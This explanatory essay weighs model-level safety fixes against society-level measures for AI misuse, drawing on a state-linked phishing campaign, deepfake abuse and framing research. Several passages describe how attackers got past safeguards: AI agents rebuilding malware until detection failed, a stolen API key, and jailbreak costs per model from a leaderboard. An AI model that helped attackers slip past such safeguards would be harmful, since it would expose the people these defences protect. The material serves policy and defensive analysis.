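# AI capability or social conditions: how explaining a harm shapes the choice of safety measures

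## Models, users and surroundings: the causes of an AI harm

Harms involving artificial intelligence (AI) rarely have a single cause. A developer built a model that could do the damaging thing, someone wanted it done, and a platform, bank, employer or law failed to prevent it. People who work on AI safety and policy tend to explain such harms in one of two ways. A *capability framing* explains a harm mainly by what the model can do, while a *society framing* explains it mainly by the conditions around the model: the motives of its users, and the platforms, payment systems, laws and institutions they work through. The two framings suggest different remedies, and there is not enough money, staff or political attention to pursue all of them fully.

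Spear phishing is a useful first case because its steps are easy to tell apart. Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the victim trusts in order to get a password, a payment or access to a computer. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person or organisation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such campaign, which the company found running on its own Claude models. The operators, whom Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence firms, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They used AI to gather public information and build lists of targets. Automated workflows then registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The main technique, device code phishing, abuses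 a legitimate sign-in procedure. The victim types a short code into the email provider's genuine page, which gives the attacker's device access to the account. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the system to learn its design, parts and suppliers.

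### Five steps from model to damage

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, break harms of this sort into a five-step causal chain: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is a criminal who spear-phishes an arms manufacturer and sells the files to a foreign state, so the chain applies to the Russian campaign with almost no changes.

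The chain of causes begins when a company trains a model that can write convincing messages and working code. The developer can break the chain at this point by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but refusals stop only some attackers. In July 2025 Kimsuky, a hacking group that researchers believe the North Korean government sponsors, sent a military-related organisation in South Korea an email that posed as correspondence about identity cards and had malicious code attached. The ID card image was probably AI-made, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025), although chatbots normally refuse requests to copy military IDs. Fortune (2025) named ChatGPT as the tool. Requests for phishing emails are even harder for a model to refuse, because the text can look like any other business letter.

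Diffusion is the step at which the model reaches users. Developers can keep a model to themselves, offer it only inside their own app, or sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. In all these arrangements the developer still holds the model and can decide who gets access to which capabilities. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic routes the riskier cyber requests that both attackers and defenders might make through a verification programme, so that people who protect networks can keep using its models.

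The developer loses that control with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that turn an input into an output. Release is irreversible (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A hosting site can delete its copy, which does hinder casual abusers, but other people will have stored or re-uploaded theirs, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Developers can still act before release, above all by filtering harmful material out of the training data. Filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, so it does little against phishing. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed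 ones, depending on the ability. Within about a year, a downloadable model may well be able to help a phisher as much as a closed model can today.

A *model-level fix* is a change in what a model can do, what it will do or who may use it, made by whoever builds or runs it. Training a model to refuse and checking who may use it are both examples. The measures from the third step onwards are *society-level measures*, which lower the harm while leaving the model and its availability as they are. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to the step each prevents.

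Use begins when somebody applies the model to a purpose that could do harm. Avoidance makes that harder or less attractive. The Russian operators drew up target lists partly from public sources, so a drone maker that kept its engineers' names and addresses off the web would have given them less information. The threat of prosecution is also avoidance, because it deters people before they act, even though a trial comes after the crime. It probably has little effect on spies whose own government protects them, and more on ordinary fraudsters.

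Initial harm is the first success of the attacker's plan, in this case getting into the mailbox. Defence lowers the chance of that success after the email has been sent. Companies can filter their mail, train their staff and flag suspicious messages. The standard advice to check the web address carefully is less useful against device code phishing, because the address is genuine. That strengthens the case for another precaution on Bernardi and colleagues' list, which is to give very few employees access to the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, so that a stolen login exposes less.

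Impact is the further damage that follows the break-in. For the drone makers, a hostile army could learn how to copy their drones or blind them. Remedy reduces this damage after the initial harm has happened. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a company keep false documents among the real ones on its servers, and that governments reduce the incentive for staff with unwritten know-how to work for the foreign power. Remedies for financial losses can be simpler, and Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* mentions insurance or compensation for the victims.

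### One attack, two true explanations

Both framings describe the Russian campaign correctly. The strongest detail in Anthropic's account for the capability framing is that when a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote and rebuilt the code until the product no longer detected it. A new detection therefore no longer gave defenders the extra time it used to. Anthropic also reports that individual operators now sustain campaigns against many victims that would have needed a team of skilled people a year earlier. Without the models, the operation would be slower and more expensive.

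The evidence supports the society framing just as well. Russia is at war with Ukraine and has strong reasons to want drone technology. Its spies were phishing ministries before language models could write a passable email. Email providers offered a sign-in procedure that strangers could abuse. At least three companies that run hotel WiFi lost control of administrator logins, and the group used these to redirect guests' traffic to its own servers. Closing any of these security gaps would also shrink the operation.

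Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The risk comes from the combination of the model, the attacker and the target's weaknesses, so a higher score on a test of hacking skill is, on its own, weak evidence of how much damage will follow. Jackson and colleagues were concerned with catastrophic misuse, mainly cyberattacks and weapons, but their reasoning also applies to a stolen mailbox. If it is right, people who hold the two framings can agree on every fact of the case and disagree only about which cause was the main one.

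### Measures on the borderline

Whether a safety measure is model-level or society-level depends on what it changes, regardless of who required it. A law that requires developers to block harmful requests is a model-level measure because it works through the model. An AI spam filter doesn't change the attacker's model, so it is a society-level measure. Some cases are less clear.

Bernardi and colleagues place account bans at diffusion, since a ban changes who may use the model, but in practice the work resembles policing. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, only a subset of its bans in that period. The company had found these accounts through automated detection and human investigation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports a similar case from August 2026,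 in which OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. Such bans come after the abuse that exposed the accounts, so they can only prevent further abuse. They also work badly when the account belongs to somebody else. According to Anthropic, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A ban that hits the right account, however, does not affect honest users. The ban itself is a model-level fix, but when the provider also passes what it has learned to the authorities or to other companies, as Anthropic did where it thought this appropriate, that sharing is a society-level measure.

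Watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a text, picture or recording as AI-made, are harder to classify. Bernardi and colleagues list watermarking under diffusion, among the safeguards a provider can impose on a model kept behind an API, yet they put provenance and detection tools under defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups watermarks with tools for tracking AI output once it is in circulation, separately from both safer models and deployment controls. The confusion arises because a watermark prevents nothing until a platform, a mail service or a reader checks for it. People who want to remove it often can. It seems most sensible to treat adding the watermark as a model-level fix and checking for it as a society-level measure, and to expect little from either alone.

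When a chatbot is built into a social network, the steps in the chain are hard to separate. On X, for example, one company controls both the Grok model and the network where its output spreads. A user can request a picture and publish it in a single post, so use and initial harm almost coincide. Stopping Grok from editing photographs of people is a model-level fix, while deleting the resulting posts or showing them to fewer people is a society-level measure, though the same staff might do both. Bernardi and colleagues accept that real events contain far more than five steps and can be mapped onto the chain in several equally valid ways. They advise choosing the use, harm or impact of interest first, then placing the other steps around it.

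### Where to act

If the links in the chain stayed put, choosing among them would be a matter of bookkeeping. Expected damage would be a product:

chance that a capable model exists × chance that the attacker can get it × chance that he uses it for this × chance that the attack succeeds × damage if it does

Halving any one factor would halve the total, but a government choosing which one to halve has to consider more than price. Attackers adapt to safety measures. A phisher refused by one model can try another, and spies who cannot fool a ministry's staff at their desks can target them over hotel WiFi. Measures also burden people who have done nothing wrong. A model that declines to write persuasive emails hinders sales offices, and requiring a second approval for each sensitive file slows down the engineers who need it.

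The record so far does not favour either model safeguards or societal resilience (a society's capacity to withstand a harm, recover from it and adapt). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers still get past model safeguards at a high rate, and efforts at societal resilience are uneven and largely untested. In 2026, Casper and colleagues added resilience to the three existing areas of safety research, arguing that growing numbers of incidents had shown prevention alone to be insufficient.

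People disagree about where along the chain an extra hour or dollar would do the most good. Some would put most of the effort into development and diffusion, where one developer's decision reaches every user of a model at once. Others would put it into use, initial harm and impact, where a measure can work whichever model the attacker has. A third group would decide separately for each harm.

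## How naming a cause steers the choice of remedy

People who disagree about where to intervene to address an AI harm often disagree first about what caused it. Almost any event has many causes, in the sense that it would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. A fire started by a match also needs fuel and oxygen, but nearly everyone names the match as the cause and treats the oxygen as background. Philosophers call this habit causal selection.

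In *Road Safety Research in the Perspective of Policy Analysis*, Thompson (1975) describes a more complicated case. A driver swerves when the car ahead slows suddenly to turn right. He slides across the road into a metal barrier, spins into the path of an oncoming car and dies in the ambulance. Thompson lists nine groups of changes that might have saved him. The driver could have skipped the beers with his co-workers or kept a longer distance. The driver in front might have seen the turn earlier if the sign had been better placed. A turn-off lane would have removed the need to brake in traffic, and a softer barrier would have absorbed the blow instead of throwing the car back onto the road. A seat belt or a faster ambulance might have been enough.

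Measuring how much each factor contributed to a harm doesn't settle which one is the cause. If a man dies in a car crash and would have lived with either a seat belt or a better barrier, the lack of each accounts for the whole death, and the shares add up to 200 percent. The same is true of the steps that lead from an AI model to the damage, so anyone who singles out one step as *the* cause is choosing it by something other than the size of its contribution.

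### Why the match and not the oxygen

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré, examines how courts and ordinary speakers decide what to call the cause of an event. Hart and Honoré found that people tend to name whatever departs from the normal course of things, so they say a fire was caused by a lit match rather than by the oxygen in the air. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of part of its process, they would call an oxygen leak the cause. People also tend to stop looking for causes once they reach a free, informed act by someone who meant to do harm. If a careless neighbour leaves a can of petrol in the street and an arsonist uses it, they say that the arsonist caused the fire and the neighbour only gave him the opportunity. The law can still hold the neighbour liable for providing that opportunity, but on a separate ground.

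People who have all the facts right can still name different causes, because what counts as normal depends on who is asking. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant blames a famine on the drought, while an international food authority blames the government for not building up reserves.

For AI misuse, the two tendencies favour opposite explanations. Phishing, inattentive staff and weak sign-in procedures have been around for years, so a new model stands out as abnormal, which favours the capability framing. But the phisher acts deliberately, which makes the developer look less like the cause. The first tendency is also likely to fade. As people get used to capable models, they will start to treat them as normal, and a missing precaution at a bank or an email provider will stand out instead. That could happen even if the models' real contribution to the harm stayed the same.

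### Causes that give control

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, defines one thing as a cause of another if changing the first, while leaving everything else alone, would change the second. By that definition, the match and the oxygen are equally causes of a fire. But some causes are more useful than others for explaining and controlling what happens, and Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (2010) gives three criteria for identifying the more useful ones.

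The first is stability, meaning how well the connection holds up when the background changes. In Thompson's crash, the driver's quarrel with his wife could lead to his death only because many other things also went wrong. But a seat belt protects people in many different crashes. Like the quarrel, a well-written phishing email leads to a stolen mailbox only if other things go wrong too. The filter has to let it through, the employee has to fall for it, and the sign-in procedure has to accept the attacker's device.

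Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect its sound, but only the dial lets the listener choose a station. A model's general ability to write fluent prose resembles the power switch, because removing it would stop both phishing emails and sales letters. Verifying customers who make risky cyber requests is closer to the dial. Policymakers care about a related property, *targetedness*, which is how much a measure affects harmful uses compared with legitimate ones.

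Woodward explains proportionality with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet chip. It is true that the pigeon pecked because the chip was scarlet, but this description is too narrow, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson chip. "Coloured" would be too broad. Blaming one company's chatbot for a phishing email is similarly too narrow if a dozen other chatbots would have written the same text, and restricting that chatbot alone would then change little. Blaming "AI" is too broad if only models with some particular ability could have done the damage.

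These criteria help to grade particular causal claims better than the contrast between normal and abnormal does, but they don't favour model-level fixes or society-level measures in general. A cause can also score well on all three when nobody has the power to change it, or when changing it costs more than the harm. Woodward developed the criteria for scientific explanation, where feasibility and cost matter less than they do to a government.

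### From a diagnosis to a policy

In politics, people rarely offer a cause on its own. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to bring together scattered research on how the presentation of an issue affects what people think of it. He defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest remedies. In his example, American journalists during the cold war treated civil wars abroad as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

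Applied to the Russian phishing campaign, each framing of AI harm comes as a package:

| Function | Capability framing | Society framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI lets a few operators attack many organisations | A hostile state is stealing military designs |
| Cause | Models that write convincing emails and rebuild malware | War, plus a sign-in procedure that strangers can abuse |
| Judgement | The developer released a dangerous tool | Russia is the aggressor, and email providers were careless |
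| Remedy | Restrict the model or its users | Change the sign-in procedure, protect the files |

Entman notes that not every text contains all four functions, but a reader who has accepted the first three rows of a column may think the fourth needs no argument. Omissions matter too. According to Entman, American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first and probably war later. The two camps argued fiercely, but negotiation hardly came up. A debate about AI can also be lively and fair but limited if everybody argues over how strictly a chatbot should refuse requests and nobody mentions the mail filter.

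Entman cites strong evidence that wording affects people's choices, but weaker evidence that naming a cause does. In one experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by only 22 percent when it was described as leaving 400 people to die. Entman also cites survey research on AIDS, in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, but mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The researchers did not change the cause of the problem in either case. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs to it.

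The political scientist Deborah Stone wrote more directly about causes. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), she argued that people in politics compete to have their account of a problem's cause accepted, because much depends on which account wins. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises her four types of cause. Accidental causes, such as earthquakes, are nobody's fault. Intentional causes involve someone who knowingly did harm, like a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. With mechanical causes, machines or people following a routine carry out somebody's will. Inadvertent causes are the unforeseen or careless side effects of actions taken for another purpose.

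The phishing campaign could be told as any type of story. The story is intentional if it is about the spies, and mechanical if it is about the automated workflows that sent their emails. It is inadvertent if a developer trained a model to help programmers and the model also helped hackers. Describing AI progress as a force that no company could have held back comes close to an accidental story, in which nobody is held responsible for the result.

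Stone also argues that a causal story gives authority to whoever has the matching remedy, as well as identifying who should stop, pay or face punishment. If a government decides that phishing is a problem of model behaviour, AI developers and the specialists who test models become its natural advisers and are likely to receive funding. If it decides that the problem is insecure email, the authority goes to network engineers and telecoms regulators. Each group has a reason to promote the cause it knows how to treat. Its claims are therefore worth checking, though it may be right, since people often acquire expertise in a cause because it matters.

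### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

All this assumes that people who are given a cause will favour the matching remedy. The best-known experiments on this are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictitious American city. The report described crime either as a wild beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it, and participants then wrote down what the city should do. Most favoured enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, but a larger share did so after reading about the beast. Those who had read about the virus were more inclined towards social reform, such as better education and less poverty.

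In a second experiment, the two texts differed only in whether they called crime a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. In the beast group, 71 percent called for enforcement, compared with 54 percent in the virus group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported four more experiments in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013). Participants rarely named the metaphor as an influence, and in two of the experiments it affected even those who could not remember which one they had read.

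Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted this result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* The original experiments had no version without a metaphor, so they could not show whether "beast" had increased support for enforcement or "virus" had reduced it. The text also contained other figurative language that might have reinforced the key word, such as the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened". Steen and his colleagues added a neutral version and versions without the supporting language, and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's views before as well as after reading. They found no difference between the effects of "beast" and "virus". Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever word the text used.

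Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They repeated their earlier studies, found the effect again and compared the new answers with those collected between 2008 and 2011. They pointed out that public opinion on issues such as crime shifts over time, and that researchers measuring the effect of a metaphor have to allow for this.

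The effect is probably real but fragile. A gap of 17 percentage points from one word is large, but a careful team looked for the effect four times and did not find it. The experiments also tested something weaker than a causal claim. The word "virus" only hints that crime has social causes, whereas a news report that blames a model for a fraud states the cause explicitly. An explicit claim might influence readers more, or it might prompt them to argue against it.

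Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan ran an experiment closer to AI, about a computer-generated portrait, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). Describing the AI system as an agent instead of a tool changed how participants divided credit and responsibility among those involved. This supports the idea that descriptions affect blame, but whether blame affects the choice of remedy needs a different test. Researchers could give two groups the same account of an AI-assisted fraud, explaining it to one group by what the model could do and to the other by what the bank failed to check. Both groups would then divide a fixed budget among the same list of measures.

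### Haddon's tigers

Even if everyone agreed on the main cause of a harm, the best remedy might not target that cause. The textbook chapter *Establishing Causality* advises directing policy at the underlying cause, and compares policies that miss it to a band-aid on a broken arm. But the comparison works against this advice, because the right treatment for a broken arm is a cast, which does nothing about whatever made the patient fall.

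William Haddon, a physician who led the American federal agency for highway safety, made the general argument in a short 1970 essay called "On the Escape of Tigers". Haddon saw an injury as the result of energy reaching a body faster or in larger amounts than the body can stand. He listed ten strategies against this, from never building up the energy to repairing the damage afterwards. The tigers in the title illustrate the third strategy, preventing a hazard's release. Haddon argued that there is no logical reason for the ranking of countermeasures to follow the ranking of causes. Well-packed teacups survive the post whether postal workers shake them, drop them or pile other parcels on top, so the sender doesn't need to find out which of these is the main cause of breakage, or to reform the postal service.

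In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) preferred to prevent car-crash injuries with "passive" protection, which works without any effort by the person it protects. Drinking was probably the most important human factor in serious crashes. Between half and three-quarters of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. But airbags and well-designed guardrails protect drunk drivers as well as beginners, suicidal drivers, and people whose brakes fail or who hit ice. Attempts to change how people behaved in their cars had a poor record. One professionally made television campaign for seat belts, which would have cost about seven million dollars to show nationally, ran on one of two cable systems in the same community and did not raise belt use.

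Ten years after the tigers essay, Haddon gave an example of blame deciding the remedy in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*. Car manufacturers had resisted requirements for automatic crash protection for more than 12 years, arguing that safety was the individual driver's responsibility. The fact that many drivers were at fault was not a reason to oppose airbags. Haddon wrote that, by the same reasoning, parents would still be trying to prevent polio by keeping children out of swimming pools instead of vaccinating them. He was not neutral, since he ran an institute for the insurance industry, which pays less when cars are safer, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

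In his main example, Haddon wanted to change the product, while the public blamed people's behaviour, so he should not be read as supporting the society framing. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, point out that most of his ten strategies change people's surroundings without asking anything of them, but that the first raises the question of whether some products should exist at all. An AI developer that decides not to train a model with a dangerous ability is following the first strategy, while a company that limits access to its most sensitive files is following one of the later ones.

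The analogy with icy roads is weak in one respect, because phishers adapt and can look for people without protection. Haddon's list helps people notice options they would otherwise have ruled out, but he did not offer it as a formula for choosing among measures.

### Two different mistakes

Haddon's argument lets us separate two errors that are easy to confuse. The first is blaming the wrong cause. Thompson mentions a study in which many of the adult pedestrians who died in road accidents had no driving licence. This may be because people without a licence walk more, in which case it would be a mistake to blame their judgement of traffic and start teaching them. Another study linked pedestrian deaths to being foreign-born and to having no spouse, but both links disappeared when the researchers compared people of the same age. Older pedestrians were at greater risk, and more of them were foreign-born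 or single.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, sees the same error in universities, which blame dropout on students' weaknesses and offer them support, even though rigid course sequences turn small setbacks into long delays. Paz thinks regulators who sort AI systems into risk classes make a similar mistake, because harm comes from the way a system interacts with its setting. Paz is arguing by analogy, and the evidence comes mostly from engineering students.

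The second error is to assume that a remedy must target whoever or whatever is to blame. People can make this error even when their diagnosis is perfect. Russian spies are to blame for the stolen drone designs, but the email provider can change the sign-in procedure.

Suppose that phishing costs a country $100 million a year and would cost $90 million if AI did not exist. The *marginal risk* of AI, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it, is then $10 million. Even a perfect model-level fix could save no more than that, so a minister who expects it to save most of the $100 million has made the first of the two errors.

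Now suppose that losses without AI would be only $20 million, so AI adds $80 million. The capability framing is then right about the main cause. But if a model-level fix stops only a tenth of the AI-assisted losses, because most attackers switch to an open-weight model, it saves $8 million. A better sign-in procedure that halved all phishing losses would save $50 million. Choosing the model-level fix because AI is the main cause would be the second error. But if the model-level fix stopped three-quarters of the AI-assisted losses, it would save $60 million and be the better choice, unless it cost much more.

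Marginal risk sets an upper limit on what a model-level fix can achieve, but it is little help in predicting how close a real fix will come to that limit. To estimate the limit, people need to know what would have happened without AI. To predict how close a fix will come, they need to know how well each measure works, what it costs and how attackers respond.

Blame is still useful for deciding who should pay. A court could find a developer partly responsible for a theft, leave the safeguard to the email provider because the provider can install it more cheaply, and order the developer to pay part of the cost.

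## The case for acting on the model

If Haddon was right about causes and countermeasures, supporters of model-level fixes only have to show that the model is a good place to intervene, not that it is the main cause of a harm. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which mostly agrees with the critics, gives a short version of the supporters' case. Changes that a developer makes when training or releasing a model can reduce misuse by everyone who uses it later, and some outputs are harmful in themselves, so stopping them at the source is most efficient. A fuller version of the case also depends on what the abusers and victims are like, and on who makes money from the model.

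### A few developers and millions of targets

When a developer changes how a hosted model answers, the change reaches every user at once. Defenders can rarely act as quickly. Each organisation targeted in the Russian phishing campaign had to protect its own mailboxes. A scam aimed at the public has millions of possible targets, some of whom will be tired or lonely on the day the message arrives.

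But a few companies also run much of the world's email, and they could protect all their customers against device code phishing by changing one sign-in procedure, whichever model the attacker used. The small number of developers is a strong argument for acting on the model only where no bank, platform or email provider is equally well placed to prevent the harm. The argument also gets weaker as more developers build models that can do the same damage.

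### Abusers who give up, victims who cannot prepare

Many abusers are probably less persistent than the Russian operators, whom a refusal from one chatbot would hardly have stopped. A *sexual deepfake* is a sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI without that person's consent. A boy who wants one of a classmate may be acting on a whim, and he may drop the idea if the app on his phone refuses. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. Abuse that common is unlikely to be the work of a few dedicated offenders, though we can't tell from the survey how many would have stopped at a refusal.

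The victims have few defences. A drone maker can filter its mail and lock up its files, but a girl whose classmate already has her photograph can do almost nothing in advance. Keeping her pictures off the internet would mean giving up much of her social life, and her friends, school and sports club post pictures too. Offenders also turn ordinary photos of children into sexual images and use them for blackmail. Among reports of financial sexual extortion in which the blackmailer's tactics could be identified, 11 percent involved threats with fabricated images, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13 percent of American victims of sexual extortion said the blackmailer had used AI. In an Australian survey, 41 percent of young victims reported digitally manipulated material, a category that also includes material made without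 AI.

Other people can help a victim by prosecuting the blackmailer or taking the pictures down, but much of that help comes after the image exists. Labelling a political video as fake may undo some of its effect, but it doesn't help much with a sexual deepfake, which can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### Outputs that are wrong in any context

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts outside it. Child sexual abuse material is one of their few exceptions. A developer doesn't need to know why somebody wants it, and honest users lose nothing when the model refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider it important to train models to refuse these requests.

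The generated images also harm children who do not appear in them. Police searching for abused children have to work through more material and decide which of the children are real. The main American reporting centre received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material connected with child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024, according to Kale and colleagues. Some of that growth could come from companies looking harder, so it does not directly measure the increase in abuse.

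Sexual deepfakes of adults are a less clear case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person pictured has consented. A developer can only prevent such images by making the model refuse all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this tradeoff is worthwhile, and many developers make it, while refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a model-level fix can make sense even when the model cannot detect misuse, if people lose little when it refuses legitimate requests.

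Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who writes about AI and law, replied to them in a blog post, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they made several important points and some mistaken ones. He argues that safety is "sometimes a model property" in that intervening on the model is sometimes sensible, while other measures belong in the system built around it or in the setting where people use it. He thinks that finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either kind of measure are unhelpful.

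The two titles contradict each other more than the arguments do. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask whether anyone can judge a model safe without knowing how people will use it, while O'Keefe asks where to act. Whether a car journey is safe depends on the driver and the road, but better brakes still prevent crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to behave well is not useless. They still differ from O'Keefe on where defences against misuse should sit by default. They want them mainly outside the model, and he declines to set a general rule. His position is easier to defend partly because he claims less, and it doesn't help a developer decide what to do about phishing emails. But he does show that a model's lack of context isn't enough reason to leave the model alone.

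### Profits and costs

A teenager shown in a deepfake gets nothing from the image generator, while the company that runs it may earn money from every subscriber. Narayanan and Kapoor write that developers morally ought to bear some of the social costs of misuse because they profit from beneficial use, but that the law has no tool to make them do so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks from their models. If a developer had to pay for all the misuse, it would have an economic reason to adopt any safeguard that cost less than the damage it prevented.

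*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* points out that car makers have to account for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when a contract forbids it. By that standard, banning sexual deepfakes in the terms of service would not excuse a developer that could foresee them.

The party that pays for a harm need not be the one that prevents it. Responsibility is therefore a reason to change the model only when that is the cheapest way to prevent the harm, or when money cannot repair the damage, as with an image that keeps circulating. The argument from responsibility is also harder to apply to a developer that gives away an open-weight model and earns nothing from the apps other people build on it.

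### How each fix works

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts fixes into three layers: the data a model learns from, the training that shapes its behaviour, and the safeguards around the finished model. It argues that these fixes should set hard limits that hold even when someone tries to break them.

Before training a model, developers filter the text or images they have collected, using automated checks to remove whatever would teach the model something dangerous. To keep out child sexual abuse images, they can avoid websites that host them and compare the digital fingerprints of files with databases of known images. For images that nobody has catalogued, they use classifiers, programs that sort content into categories.

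Removing all of those images might not be enough, because an image generator can combine things it has only seen separately. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people in glasses. The models could then produce blonde people in glasses without having seen any. Another experiment they cite used glasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity, and the model could still produce children wearing glasses after the researchers removed 94 percent of the pictures of children. A developer may therefore have to filter out adult pornography as well, and lose some lawful uses.

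The next measure is refusal training, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers also attack their own model, collect the requests that got through and train it to decline those too. They can only do this for attacks that somebody has already found, so attackers look for new ones. Refusal training also leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to suppress the knowledge itself after training, but current versions are not robust.

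Screening adds a separate check while people are using the model. Having a large model examine every message would be expensive, so the systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described start with a check of signals inside the model in use, which takes little compute, and pass suspicious cases to a stronger check. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, Anthropic's system examines the request and the answer together, while Google DeepMind's examines only the request.

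None of this helps much when an honest user and a dishonest one send the same question. A virologist and a terrorist can both write that they work in a laboratory. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes relying on facts that are harder to fake, such as a confirmed employer or a bank-style identity check. Anthropic's verification programme for risky cyber requests follows the same principle. Users lose some privacy under this approach, and an honest amateur without an institution may be shut out.

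Finally, a provider can review what an account has done over weeks or months. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging requests one at a time. An account may have sent hundreds of requests, and an analyst can learn more from them together than from any one alone. The analyst can sometimes also compare them with an attack that has already happened. The risk of losing the account may also deter some people.

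These fixes work better together. If refusal training and screening each stopped 80 percent of harmful requests, and their failures were independent, only 4 percent would get past both. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a request worded cleverly enough to get past one may be more likely to get past the other.

### How well the safeguards hold

How well a model is protected against misuse depends heavily on its developer. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models under identical conditions. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways to get past the safeguards on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would need to spend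 more than $14,000 to find one. The cost was under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's estimates are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and a skilled one would do better. The testers also held some attacks back, so the two stronger models may have weaknesses that the testers didn't find. Still, every weakness they found was of a known type that other developers already had a defence against. The gap therefore seems to come from unequal effort, so regulating developers could help close it. Until that happens, an attacker can choose the weakest model.

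Safeguards have improved. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. *Computer Weekly* reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

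Those tests focused on dangers such as weapons and hacking, which developers have strong reasons to guard against. Results for more everyday harms are less encouraging. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for several kinds of online harm, and 145 of its 420 attempts succeeded. Each attempt was a deliberate attack over several messages, so an ordinary user who simply asks would presumably succeed less often.

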